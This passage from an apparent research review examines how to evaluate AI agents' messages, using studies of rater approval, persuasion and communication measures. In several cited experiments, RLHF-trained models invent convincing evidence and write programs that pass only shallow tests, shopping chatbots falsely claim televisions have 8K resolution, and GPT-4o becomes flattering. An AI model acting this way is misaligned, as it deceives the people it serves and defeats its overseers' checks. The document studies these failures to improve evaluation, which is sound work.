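Time was the only outcome measured without asking participants. People with CollabLLM took 10.4% less time than people with the original model and 15.6% less than those whose assistant had instructions to ask questions. Sessions averaged 28.4 minutes including breaks, so the saving was probably a few minutes. Participants rated the quality of their own documents, and nobody else graded them. Their opinions may be enough for a story written for fun, but a personal statement has to impress an admissions officer, and these ratings don't establish whether CollabLLM's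 users wrote better ones.

### When raters approve of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on what happens when a model is trained for approval and the raters can't easily tell what is correct. The paper separates three rewards that developers tend to treat as one: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what the reward model predicts about that judgment. Training maximises the prediction, and the experiment compared the other two before and after training.

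It used two tasks with gold labels, meaning answers that the researchers could treat as known:

- **Reading.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Between three and five people with no time limit had established the right answer. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide.
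- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed every test in the dataset, on average 34 per problem. The ten evaluators were students with experience of Python. They had ten minutes and could run tests of their own.

For reading, Wen and colleagues trained the model separately against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. They had too few ratings to do this for programming, so they based the reward on how evaluators tested programs. Because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset.

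The evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which model had written them. For questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted the wrong output this often:

| Task and source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

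The rises of 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming in the paper's summary are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted wrong outputs about 60% more often in both cases. Overall approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 points while correctness barely changed, so a developer who looked only at approval would have thought the model had improved.

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped arguing for both answers at once. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the kind of tests people write. One wrong program passed all four tests its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so they hadn't become lazy.

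Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the models with a reward for actual correctness, and these versions misled people far less often when their answers were wrong, so the problem was the reward and not reinforcement learning itself. But no group judged the questions without seeing the model's arguments, so the experiment can't show whether the arguments left people worse off than no message would have.

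The models were small, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Approval has also misled developers of widely used systems. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. It also cites earlier findings that raters tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs.

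### Ratings beside measured outcomes

If satisfied users usually got what they needed, developers could accept some misleading answers. Studies that compare ratings with outcomes disagree about how often satisfied users get what they need.

The result most favourable to this view comes from *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), in which people rated spoken conversations with AI systems. In conversations where the system had to carry out steps that a program could check, satisfaction correlated at 0.87 with the share of steps completed. The correlation seems to be between averages for whole systems, and averaging would cancel out many of the differences between individual users. Even so, a system that completed 61.2% of the steps got a higher rating than one that completed 64.1%.

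The correlation is much weaker for single conversations. Users of the recipe and do-it-yourself assistants who finished a task gave an average rating of 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.05 for those who never started one, but the correlation between users' ratings and how far they got was only 0.26. Average ratings over thousands of conversations might still show which of two assistants gets more people through a recipe, but one user's rating is weak evidence of whether she completed it successfully.

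Onlookers' ratings can be misleading. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people read each of 150 transcripts of agents serving simulated users. Their satisfaction scores had no significant association with whether the agent had done the job, and the agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations they rated 5 or more out of 7. They also rated clarity, respect, helpfulness and whether they would return, but all five scores largely moved together, so they may all have measured how pleasant the conversation was. The raters had no need of their own for the agent to meet, so this is better evidence against asking onlookers than against asking users.

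*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had used the system themselves. Each of the 162 participants saw a web page describing a language model, then worked with the model on an image, a job application message and some funny acronyms. A third of them saw an accurate description, a third saw a description of a weaker model, and a third saw a description of a stronger one, such as GPT-5 when they were using GPT-3.5.

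People's impressions of the model depended partly on how it had been described to them, and doing three tasks with it narrowed the gap without closing it. The quality of their work depended on which model they actually had, and the description made no significant difference. How much people changed their minds about the model was almost unrelated to how well they had done (standardised coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and ease of use, and 0.11 for intelligence). The change depended much more on whether the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and on how much their own confidence had grown.

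GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades had a correlation of only about 0.30 with human grades, though human graders agreed with one another no better. Noisy grades can hide real relationships, so the true link between performance and impressions may be stronger than the measured one. The grades were still good enough to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Developers who compare models by asking users should at least hide the models' names, though Morabito and colleagues note that this works only if users can't recognise a model by its style.

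### Can better conditions rescue ratings?

A defender of approval can answer that these people were in a hurry, lacked expertise, didn't know how things would turn out, or had nobody to help them check. Each of these conditions can be changed, and researchers have tested some of the changes.

The evaluators had three minutes for a long passage and would surely have caught more errors with more time. But the judgments behind the largest rise in the table came from people with no time limit, and the model trained on those judgments still learned to mislead people in a hurry, as users often are. The fault may lie in how the reward model imitated the original raters, not in the raters' own judgments. Nobody tested whether the trained model would also mislead people with unlimited time.

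In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people who had enough time were better at evaluating relevance, trustworthiness and stance. The experiment also suggests that access to a language model can undo some of this benefit. Among people with enough time, those who could use a model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those who had none. Participants were not rating the model's answers, so this is only indirect evidence of how well people judge the messages they receive.

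**Expert raters.** Wen and colleagues used competent evaluators but didn't compare them with stronger or weaker ones. Experts should recognise more errors in their own field, though the physicians described earlier still showed false reliance on a language model. Using experts also loses much of the appeal of measuring approval, because they are expensive and don't know the owner's purposes. An engineer can judge whether the agent's diagnosis is right, but not whether the owner had time to read it.

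**Ratings after the outcome.** This reply has the best evidence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an immediate rating depends on what the person expects to happen, which the message itself can change. A chatbot that describes a television too favourably gets a good rating before the television arrives. If people rate the advice after they know the outcome, describing the television too favourably no longer improves the rating.

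Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots on both kinds of rating, immediate and later. The chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer could see little and had a requirement such as 8K resolution. A language model playing the customer gave the ratings. For the later ratings, the program simulated whether the purchase had met the requirement. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but made the customers' real results worse. For example, the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

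The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people. They scored each decision as 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the requirement. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on later ratings |
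|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were indistinguishable, although customers of one did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. The chatbots' later ratings clearly differed.

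But later ratings depend on what the person finds out. In this experiment, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot that wrongly told them no television was suitable could keep its good rating. Luck can also mislead people. If the shop recovers by coincidence after a wrong diagnosis, the owner will still rate the diagnosis well the next day unless she learns the real cause of the failure.

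Another model can help people check an answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. They asked raters whether each of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models was accurate. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, the majority vote of several people 80.6%, and an AI system that searched the web 87.7%.

The AI system was less reliable when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people also saw the evidence that the AI had found, but not its explanation, verdict or confidence. When the assistant showed those too, people relied on it too much. As raters improved with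 practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that included more of the AI's opinions made them worse.

Other results are mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which assistance gave human judges no overall advantage. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged questions before and after AI systems argued for opposing answers, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related topics the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the models sometimes invent flaws. Wen and colleagues add that few researchers have tried such assistance on errors as misleading as those in their experiment, where raters would need it most.

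All of this assistance helps people judge whether something is true. It doesn't help the shop's owner judge the apology to her customers, but she needs little help to say which draft she prefers.

### Where approval is sound evidence

A recipient's approval is good evidence about anything that she can observe and that matters because it matters to her. The agent's owner is the authority on whether a report was too long, whether its tone annoyed her, whether the agent's questions felt like a waste of time, and which apology sounds like her. On these matters, a researcher's test would at best be a substitute for asking her. CollabLLM's ratings are convincing evidence that people enjoyed working with it.

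Average ratings can also help compare systems on tasks where users soon see the results, if they don't know which system they are using. Developers should still occasionally check the ratings against measured outcomes, since users can be slightly more satisfied with the system that produces worse outcomes.

Her approval is poor evidence that the diagnosis was correct, that the agent left out nothing important, or that she could manage without it next month. She can't mark a report down for omitting a risk she doesn't know about. Problems that raters can't see matter more than carelessness to a developer who trains on ratings, because careless ratings are mostly noise, while a model can learn to exploit a mistake that raters make consistently.

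This answers much of the charge of paternalism. The shopper who was happy with her television until it arrived gave both ratings herself, so someone who counts the second is still deferring to her judgment, at a point when she knows more. The charge still applies when a person already knows what she is giving up and would choose the same way again. If the owner understands that the brief report leaves her less prepared for the next failure and still wants it, a low comprehension score doesn't show that she is wrong.

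## Can a better result be credited to the messages?

Suppose that shop owners who have an AI agent get their payments working again sooner than owners who don't. The agents may have repaired some of the faults themselves, the owners may have tried harder because they had an agent, or the owners may have learned something useful from the agents' messages. Only the last explanation is a reason to train agents to write such messages.

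The same doubt about whether the messages caused a better result applies to studies that measure recovered shops, beliefs, understanding or satisfaction. It applied, for example, to the edit summaries from Balepur and colleagues' coding agent.

### Messages that predict without influencing

This question is easiest to study with artificial agents, because a researcher can stop a neural network, change one message and run it again. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two parts of communication. Positive signalling means that a speaker's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes what the listener does, compared with receiving a blank one.

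Lowe and colleagues found that agents sometimes signal even when no other agent listens, although such signals earn them nothing. In their experiment, two networks each chose an action, and a table set each network's payoff for every combination of actions. Each round used a new random table, which both networks could see. Before acting, they sent each other one symbol. The symbols were cheap talk, meaning that sending one didn't lower a network's payoff or commit it to an action.

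The researchers measured signalling by speaker consistency:

SC = Σ p(a, m) × log(p(a, m) ÷ (p(a) × p(m))).

Here p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the speaker sends message m and then takes action a, p(a) and p(m) are the overall shares of that action and that message, and the sum runs over all actions and messages. If messages and actions are unrelated, p(a, m) equals p(a) × p(m), so every logarithm is zero and so is the sum. With two equally common actions and natural logarithms, the sum is at most 0.69, which it reaches when the action can always be predicted from the message.

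In the smallest game, with two actions per player, speaker consistency reached about 0.20 after training, compared with 0.001 for random symbols. In one pair, a player's messages clearly indicated its next action. A reader of the game records would have concluded that the networks had learned to communicate.

The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every symbol with a random one before the other player saw it. The original symbols could no longer influence the other player, but speaker consistency was still 0.198, compared with 0.202 in the normal game.

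This happened because each network computed its action and its symbol from the same internal features. Training for good actions sorted those features by action, and the symbols became correlated with the actions as a by-product. Even when the researchers left the part that chose symbols untrained, speaker consistency was 0.171. It fell to 0.028 when they used separate networks for actions and symbols. The symbols also told listeners little they could use, since a network could predict the other player's action about as well from the payoff table alone.

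An agent's reports to a person can have the same weakness for a more ordinary reason. A summary can match the agent's work perfectly and change nothing because the owner never opens it. Xu and colleagues measured signalling when they checked how much of an agent's work its reports contained. This measurement is useful because a report that leaves out a risk can't warn anyone about it, but it doesn't show that a complete report would have changed what the reader did.

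### How much a message changes the listener's behaviour

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues use nearly the same formula, with two changes. The action is now the listener's, and the experimenter inserts each possible message while keeping everything else about the situation the same. In one situation, the causal influence is

Σ p(m) × p(a | m) × log(p(a | m) ÷ p(a)),

where p(m) is the probability that the speaker would send m in that situation, p(a | m) is the probability that the listener takes action a on receiving m, and p(a) is the listener's average probability of taking a across the messages. The experimenter calculates this for many situations and takes the average.

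Suppose there are two equally likely messages, and the listener takes action 1 with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. Across both messages, it takes each action half the time. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, either message contributes the same amount, and the causal influence is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

A listener that always obeyed would score 1 bit, and one that ignored the messages would score 0.

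Influence should be measured within each situation and then averaged, because pooling the rounds first can hide it. In the payoff game, the best reply to "I'll take action 1" depends on the table, so a good listener responds to the same message differently in different rounds. If the pattern in the example reverses in half of all situations, the listener takes action 1 half the time after either message. A measure that pools all the rounds before comparing the messages therefore gives zero, even though the influence in every situation is 0.53 bits. Lowe and colleagues point out this fault in instantaneous coordination, an earlier measure and the only one in their survey designed to detect listening.

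Experiments with people can go wrong in the same way. Accurate reports might lead every owner with a faulty update to undo it and every other owner to keep it. The overall share who undo the update could still be the same as among owners who had no reports and were guessing. A researcher who compared only those shares would miss a large effect.

In the payoff game, the networks barely listened. In 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, causal influence was within 2% of the value that means no influence at all. (That value is 1.386 in the published results for the smallest game, although the formula gives 0. It is the natural logarithm of 4, the number of available symbols, so the published figures seem to include a constant.)

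Messages can influence a listener's actions without improving them. Suppose that following the messages in the example leads the listener to the right action 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the speaker swaps its two messages, the listener is right only 10% of the time. The influence is 0.53 bits in both cases because the formula doesn't include payoffs, even though accuracy is 40 percentage points above guessing in the first case and 40 below in the second. To find out whether an agent's messages help or harm, a researcher needs to measure their behavioural value, which scores the decisions themselves.

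A message can also pass the comparison with a blank message when its content makes no difference. For example, an owner might undo her latest update whenever any alert arrives. The agent's report changes what she does compared with silence, but she would have done the same if it had blamed the payment company. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) therefore counts how many other messages would have produced a different action.

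### Control groups for people

Researchers can't try every possible message on the shop owner, so they compare randomly assigned groups. What they can conclude depends on what the comparison group gets:

| Comparison group | What a better result with the agent's messages rules out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | That people would have done as well anyway | Whether the agent's work, its presence or its messages helped |
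| A silent agent that does the same work | That the agent's work or presence explains the gain | Whether any message would have helped, for instance by making people stop and think |
| An irrelevant message, or a real one from another case | That getting any message is enough | Whether people needed the agent or only the facts |
| The same facts as fixed text | That the facts alone explain the gain | Whether timing, wording or the chance to ask questions mattered |
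| A message from a human helper | That any competent helper would do as well | Whether the words mattered, or knowing that an AI sent them |

The randomly highlighted words in the hotel-review study described earlier served as an irrelevant message of this kind.

These controls have problems too. A report from another shop may lead the owner to look for the wrong fault, which makes the real reports look better than they are. If the report is obviously irrelevant, she may stop reading, and then it no longer controls for the effort of reading. Sending no message can also distort the comparison. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network trained with messages may fail when they are blank simply because the input is unfamiliar, and they recommend training separate agents without messages from the start. People who are used to an agent's reports may also waste time waiting for one.

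The choice of control can greatly change the measured gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can restart the payment software and that 40% of owners with no agent recover within an hour. That rises to 55% with a silent agent, 57% with a report from another shop, 66% with the relevant facts in a fixed note, and 70% with the agent's own messages in a live conversation. A study that compared only this last group with the owners who had no agent would find a gain of 30 points. Half of that gain would come from the agent's work and presence, and the live conversation would add only 4 points over the fixed note.

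The finer comparisons also require many more owners. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 30-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 40 owners in each group. Detecting the 4-point gap takes about 2,100 in each group. This is probably one reason so many studies use only the coarser controls.

### Cheap talk with a machine

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared two versions of an agent called S#, one that could talk and one that was silent. S# plays repeated games in which the players' interests partly conflict. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none.

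S# has a set of strategies and follows one for several rounds before it chooses again. When talk is allowed, it can start each round by sending phrases from a fixed list to describe its current plan. It also reads its partner's messages and favours strategies that fit what the partner last proposed. When talk isn't allowed, it chooses among the same strategies without sending or reading messages.

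In the last of three studies, 66 people played three games with each other or with S#. The screen didn't show whether their partner was a person or S#. Without talk, neither pairs of people nor mixed pairs cooperated often. Cheap talk doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, for both kinds of pair.

This design excludes two of the rival explanations. S# had the same strategies available with and without talk, and many people couldn't tell it from a person, so they couldn't have tried harder because it was an AI.

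However, people's messages also changed what S# did, so some of the extra cooperation may have come from S# responding to their proposals rather than from its own messages. When S# played copies of itself, sending messages and responding to them both helped. To separate the two effects with people, researchers would need one version of S# that sends messages but ignores the replies, and another that acts on people's messages but sends none.

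The messages may also have worked because S# kept its word. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in an incomplete preprint of the paper, report that S# typically carried out the plans it announced, while a sizable share of people broke some of their promises. Many people also abandoned cooperation after it had been going well, which nearly always cost them points. The preprint estimates that if people had been as honest and loyal as S#, two people would have cooperated nearly as much as two copies of S#. If S# had sent phrases unrelated to its plans, we would know how much of the gain depended on keeping promises and how much on simply having a friendly-sounding partner. (S# was not especially friendly, in fact. It used more threats and hostile remarks than people did, and people used more praise.)

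Messages seem to matter more for cooperation with people than for cooperation between machines. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that without messages, S# often fails to establish cooperation with people but does substantially better with machines like itself. A developer who tested S# only against copies of itself would have underestimated how much its messages help.

### A maze with a talking or silent partner

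In the games that S# played, talk mainly helped people coordinate their plans. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) uses a game in which each player has facts that the other lacks. Two players take turns moving one token through a maze on a 9 × 9 grid. Each sees different walls, and only one can see the treasure they are both trying to reach.

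Their agent used a language model to reduce each human message to a simple intention, such as "move left" or "no". A planning program then simulated possible continuations and chose a move. The agent could ask its partner to move in some direction, explain that a wall was in the way, or answer a question. The silent agent used the same planning program but could not send or receive messages.

The researchers recruited 150 people. Each played five rounds with either another person, the talking agent or the silent agent. Teams with the talking agent reached the treasure in fewer turns than teams with the silent one in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). They usually took no longer, even though typing takes time. Pairs of people needed fewer turns than teams with either agent.

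In the fifth round, a long wall blocked every direct route to the treasure. Talking to the agent didn't help there, and pairs of people did far better. Chen and colleagues suspect that this maze required planning many moves ahead, while the agent could discuss only the next move. An agent's messages may therefore help with one problem but not with another that looks similar.

The silent partner is again a good control for the agent's planning skill, but not for what the agent learned from people. The talking agent remembered the moves its partner had rejected and stopped considering them, so part of the improvement came from people informing the agent. The best evidence that the agent's own messages helped is that talking teams took fewer turns in both the second and fourth rounds, when only the agent could see the treasure.

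The evidence is also somewhat weaker than the p-value indicates. The reported test appears to treat its 630 observations as independent, although each team contributed several rounds. Rounds by the same team tend to resemble one another, so they contain less information than the same number of rounds by different teams. And we can't tell whether the agent's questions were worth people's attention. The agent sent about 18 messages per round, roughly twice as many as its human partner, and nobody tested a version that sent fewer.

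### Forecasting teams with and without an agent

A better result is easier to credit to the messages when the agent can only talk, because it can't improve the result by doing the work itself. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) studied such an agent by adding it to groups of four or five baseball fans who were forecasting games in a text chat. The agent followed the discussion, looked for missing information, searched the web and posted short facts with their sources. It sent 18% of the messages in the groups it joined.

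The study covered 34 games over five days, with 24 to 32 people each day. For each question, half of the groups had the agent, and the researchers swapped the halves before the next question. Each group therefore made forecasts both with and without the agent, and each game had forecasts of both kinds. This guards against giving the agent the better groups or the easier games.

Groups with the agent forecast the winner correctly in 42 of 55 forecasts (76.4%), compared with 33 of 55 (60.0%) for groups without it (p = 0.050), a difference of only nine forecasts. A simple calculation that treats the forecasts as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −1 to 34 percentage points, so the true effect could be very large or close to nothing.

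A measure that also counted how far each forecast missed gave stronger evidence. The average error was 25% lower with the agent (p = 0.006). But the agent made no significant difference when the groups forecast whether the total number of runs would be above or below the betting line. They were right 41.2% of the time with the agent and 44.9% without it. Schumann and colleagues suggest that the fans knew too little about total runs to use the agent's facts. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

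The groups with the agent also did much better than the betting odds, which implied an accuracy of about 56%. The researchers count this as further evidence for the agent. I expect bookmakers already know how a pitcher has been performing, so a 20-point advantage over them from a few minutes of web searches seems more likely to reflect some luck.

Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, the company that owns the chat platform and the agent's software. That software also inferred each group's forecast from what people wrote in the chat. Repeating the study with independent researchers and a plain vote at the end would remove both concerns.

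If the gain is real, the agent's messages probably caused it, since the agent had no other way to affect the forecasts. People wrote 0.66 messages per minute with or without the agent, so there is no sign that its presence made them discuss the games more. But no group received the same facts in a fixed note, so the experiment can't show whether the agent's timing and its reading of the discussion helped more than a page of recent statistics would have.

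One example from the study shows how hard it is to judge a single message. A group favoured the Boston Red Sox over the San Francisco Giants, and the agent pointed out that the Giants' pitcher had done well recently. The group became less confident in Boston and settled on a Boston win by one or two runs. Boston won by two, so the message seems to have moved the group towards the right margin even though it favoured the losing team.

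### Tracing decisions to messages

Most work with agents happens outside controlled experiments, so there is no comparison group, but the agents' messages are on record. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) used such records to trace where decisions came from. At an X-ray facility at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, one scientist directed a team of agents in three sessions to map the structure of thin films of nanoparticles. A lead agent passed work to specialists that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and drew charts.

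Setup took about two hours per session. A basic experiment of this kind had previously taken roughly six hours, but the difference is weak evidence that the messages helped, because the agents also wrote the code.

The tracing went like this:

1. Language models labelled the purpose of each message without seeing who had sent it.
2. Two separate passes listed the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections in the messages. If only one pass had found an item, two of three further checks had to confirm it.
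3. The models linked each decision to any earlier idea it took up and any evidence it relied on. Again, two of three checks had to agree.
4. They linked decisions to the changes in code that carried them out, and those changes to later findings.

By this count, 44% to 52% of all decisions in a session drew on another participant's input, as did 52% to 62% of the scientist's decisions. The scientist mostly used the lead agent's ideas and much less often used findings or corrections from the agents.

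The records also show how a message can help in a way its sender didn't intend. The scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. But the scientist noticed on an agent's chart that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent then found and fixed the fault in the code. The confirmation was correct about the setting, but the chart was more useful because it showed the actual spacing of the measurements.

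Tracing of this kind depends on judgments about what a message was for and what a decision drew on, so Luthra and colleagues had people and two OpenAI models repeat samples of the work, which Anthropic's Claude had done. They report agreement as Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The κ statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two people chose the same purpose for 57% of the sampled messages. Their κ of 0.47 implies that chance would have produced about 19% agreement, since (0.57 − 0.19) ÷ (1 − 0.19) = 0.47.

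| What the raters judged | Claude and each person | Two people | Claude and each OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose of a message | 0.44, 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.68, 0.71 |
| Whether a routine message involved interpretation | 0.16, 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.60, 0.53 |
| Whether a contribution concerned operations or science and method | 0.65 | not reported | 0.91, 0.91 |

The models agreed with one another much more than with people. They may have applied the written definitions more consistently, or they may have made the same mistakes. The people also disagreed with each other, so their labels can't be assumed correct either.

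The gap matters most for the links between messages and decisions. One person checked 13 randomly chosen decision chains and accepted eight, while each OpenAI model accepted 12. Each model agreed with the person on only seven, so it must have accepted all five chains the person rejected. On a larger sample of 450, the two models agreed with each other 91% of the time. When the researchers counted only the chains both models confirmed, the share of decisions that drew on others fell to between 37% and 46%. A human standard might lower it further, but 13 chains are too few to estimate by how much.

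Even a perfect trace would show only that a decision followed a message and adopted its proposal. The scientist might soon have had the same idea without the message. A trace can rule out a message as the cause of a decision that someone had already made, and it can show which messages are worth testing. To learn what those messages changed, researchers would have to withhold or delay some of them at random. That would be hard to justify during scarce hours at an X-ray facility, but the developers of the shop owner's agent could easily do it with reports on minor faults.

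## Can help be told apart from persuasion?

An experiment that withholds some reports at random can show that an agent's messages lead shop owners to better choices, but not whether the owners weigh what the agent tells them or simply do as it says. Both work well while the agent is usually right, but only weighing the messages gives owners any protection when the agent is wrong.

Here, persuading someone means moving her towards the position a message argues for, whether or not that position is true. Correcting a mistake is therefore a kind of persuasion too. To tell help apart from mere persuasion, researchers have to find out how much the movement depends on whether the position is true.

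### Why better answers don't settle it

Suppose people answer questions that each have two possible answers, and get half of them right on their own. An adviser then argues for one answer to each question. Of the people who disagree with the adviser, 80% switch to the adviser's answer, whether that answer is true or false. People who already agree don't change.

If the adviser is right on 90% of the questions, people's accuracy rises from 50% to 82%. Where the adviser is right, half the people already had the right answer and 80% of the rest adopt it, so 90% end up right. Where the adviser is wrong, 80% of the people who had the right answer abandon it, so 10% end up right. The average is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. Researchers who measured only this gain would conclude that the advice was a great help. But if the same people get an adviser who is right on 30% of the questions, their accuracy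 falls to 34%.

Other listeners may be more discerning, so that true messages still move 80% of those who disagree but false ones move only 20%. The two groups end up with these shares of right answers:

| | Adviser right 90% of the time | Right 50% | Right 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false messages each move 80% | 82% | 50% | 34% |
| True messages move 80%, false ones 20% | 85% | 65% | 55% |

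With the best adviser, the groups differ by only three points, so a researcher would need about 2,400 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The difference becomes obvious only when the adviser is often wrong.

Let q be how often the adviser is right, and let t and f be the shares of disagreeing people whom true and false messages move. The change in accuracy is then

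½ × (q × t − (1 − q) × f).

The formula is easier to interpret if we replace t and f with the average influence, A = (t + f) ÷ 2, and the truth advantage, D = t − f. The truth advantage is how much more often a speaker persuades when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. The change in accuracy becomes

(q − ½) × A + D ÷ 4.

Influence improves people's answers if the adviser is right more than half the time and worsens them if the adviser is right less than half the time. A truth advantage improves answers however often the adviser is right. When the adviser is right exactly half the time, influence has no net effect, so any gain must come from the truth advantage.

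A researcher can randomly assign a speaker true or false positions, count how often each kind persuades people who disagreed, and report two numbers: the average influence and the truth advantage, which is how much more often the true positions persuade. Both are needed because the truth advantage is zero for someone who believes everything and also for someone who ignores everything.

Researchers can run the test on past faults whose causes they already know, with participants who have agreed to some deception and learn the truth afterwards. Nobody should send a shop owner a false diagnosis while she is losing customers.

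### Advisers who are always, sometimes or never right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments along these lines. People first answered 30 difficult two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half of them right. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again.

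The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. Every adviser agreed with the person's original answer in two of the four and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, every adviser disagreed.

The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the last. The researchers instructed it to argue as persuasively as possible and allowed it to make things up. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct. In some conditions, participants saw the right answer after each conversation, so they learned whether the adviser had been right. The table shows the share of participants who agreed with the adviser's answer after the fifth conversation.

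| Experiment | Fifth question | Right answers shown | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One the person was sure about, and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | One the person was sure about, and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | One the person was sure about, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

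When people saw the right answers, they relied more on advisers that had been right before. Without the answers, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. An adviser that had been wrong all four times was about as persuasive as one that had always been right, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The third experiment is the best evidence, because it randomized who saw the answers.

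In the third experiment, the adviser's position in the fifth conversation was always false, and people had begun with an average confidence of 95% in the right answer. So when the adviser had a perfect record, it talked 67% of people out of something they knew. Their trust was a reasonable response to the record, but it left them more exposed to the adviser's first error.

The first experiment also shows that an adviser can strongly influence people without making their answers more accurate. The adviser was right on about half of the fifth questions but persuaded people in 79% of cases. Their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of right answers fell from 51% to 47%.

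People without feedback could still tell the advisers apart to some extent. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, the helpful adviser persuaded 83% of those who initially disagreed with it, while the unhelpful one persuaded only 53%. People also judged afterwards that the helpful adviser had made fewer mistakes. Yet in the fifth conversation they trusted both equally. They apparently resisted some false claims without concluding that the adviser was unreliable. Trust also started high, so people mostly lost it after seeing errors rather than gaining it after seeing successes.

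Outside an experiment, people seldom learn the right answer within minutes. The shop owner finds out when payments resume, but if the payment company fixed its own fault without announcing it, a wrong diagnosis will appear right.

### When the truth has an advantage

To estimate the truth advantage, Jones and colleagues pooled first and fifth conversations in which people couldn't tell from the adviser's record whether its current position was true. In 677 such conversations with a language model, people who had disagreed with the model's answer adopted it 81% of the time when it was true and 71% of the time when it was false. The average influence was therefore 76%, and the truth advantage, the difference between the two rates, was 10 percentage points.

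With these figures, the formula above implies that an adviser leaves people worse off if it is right less than 47% of the time. The threshold is 50% for people who can't tell truth from falsehood at all, so the participants' own judgement gave them very little protection.

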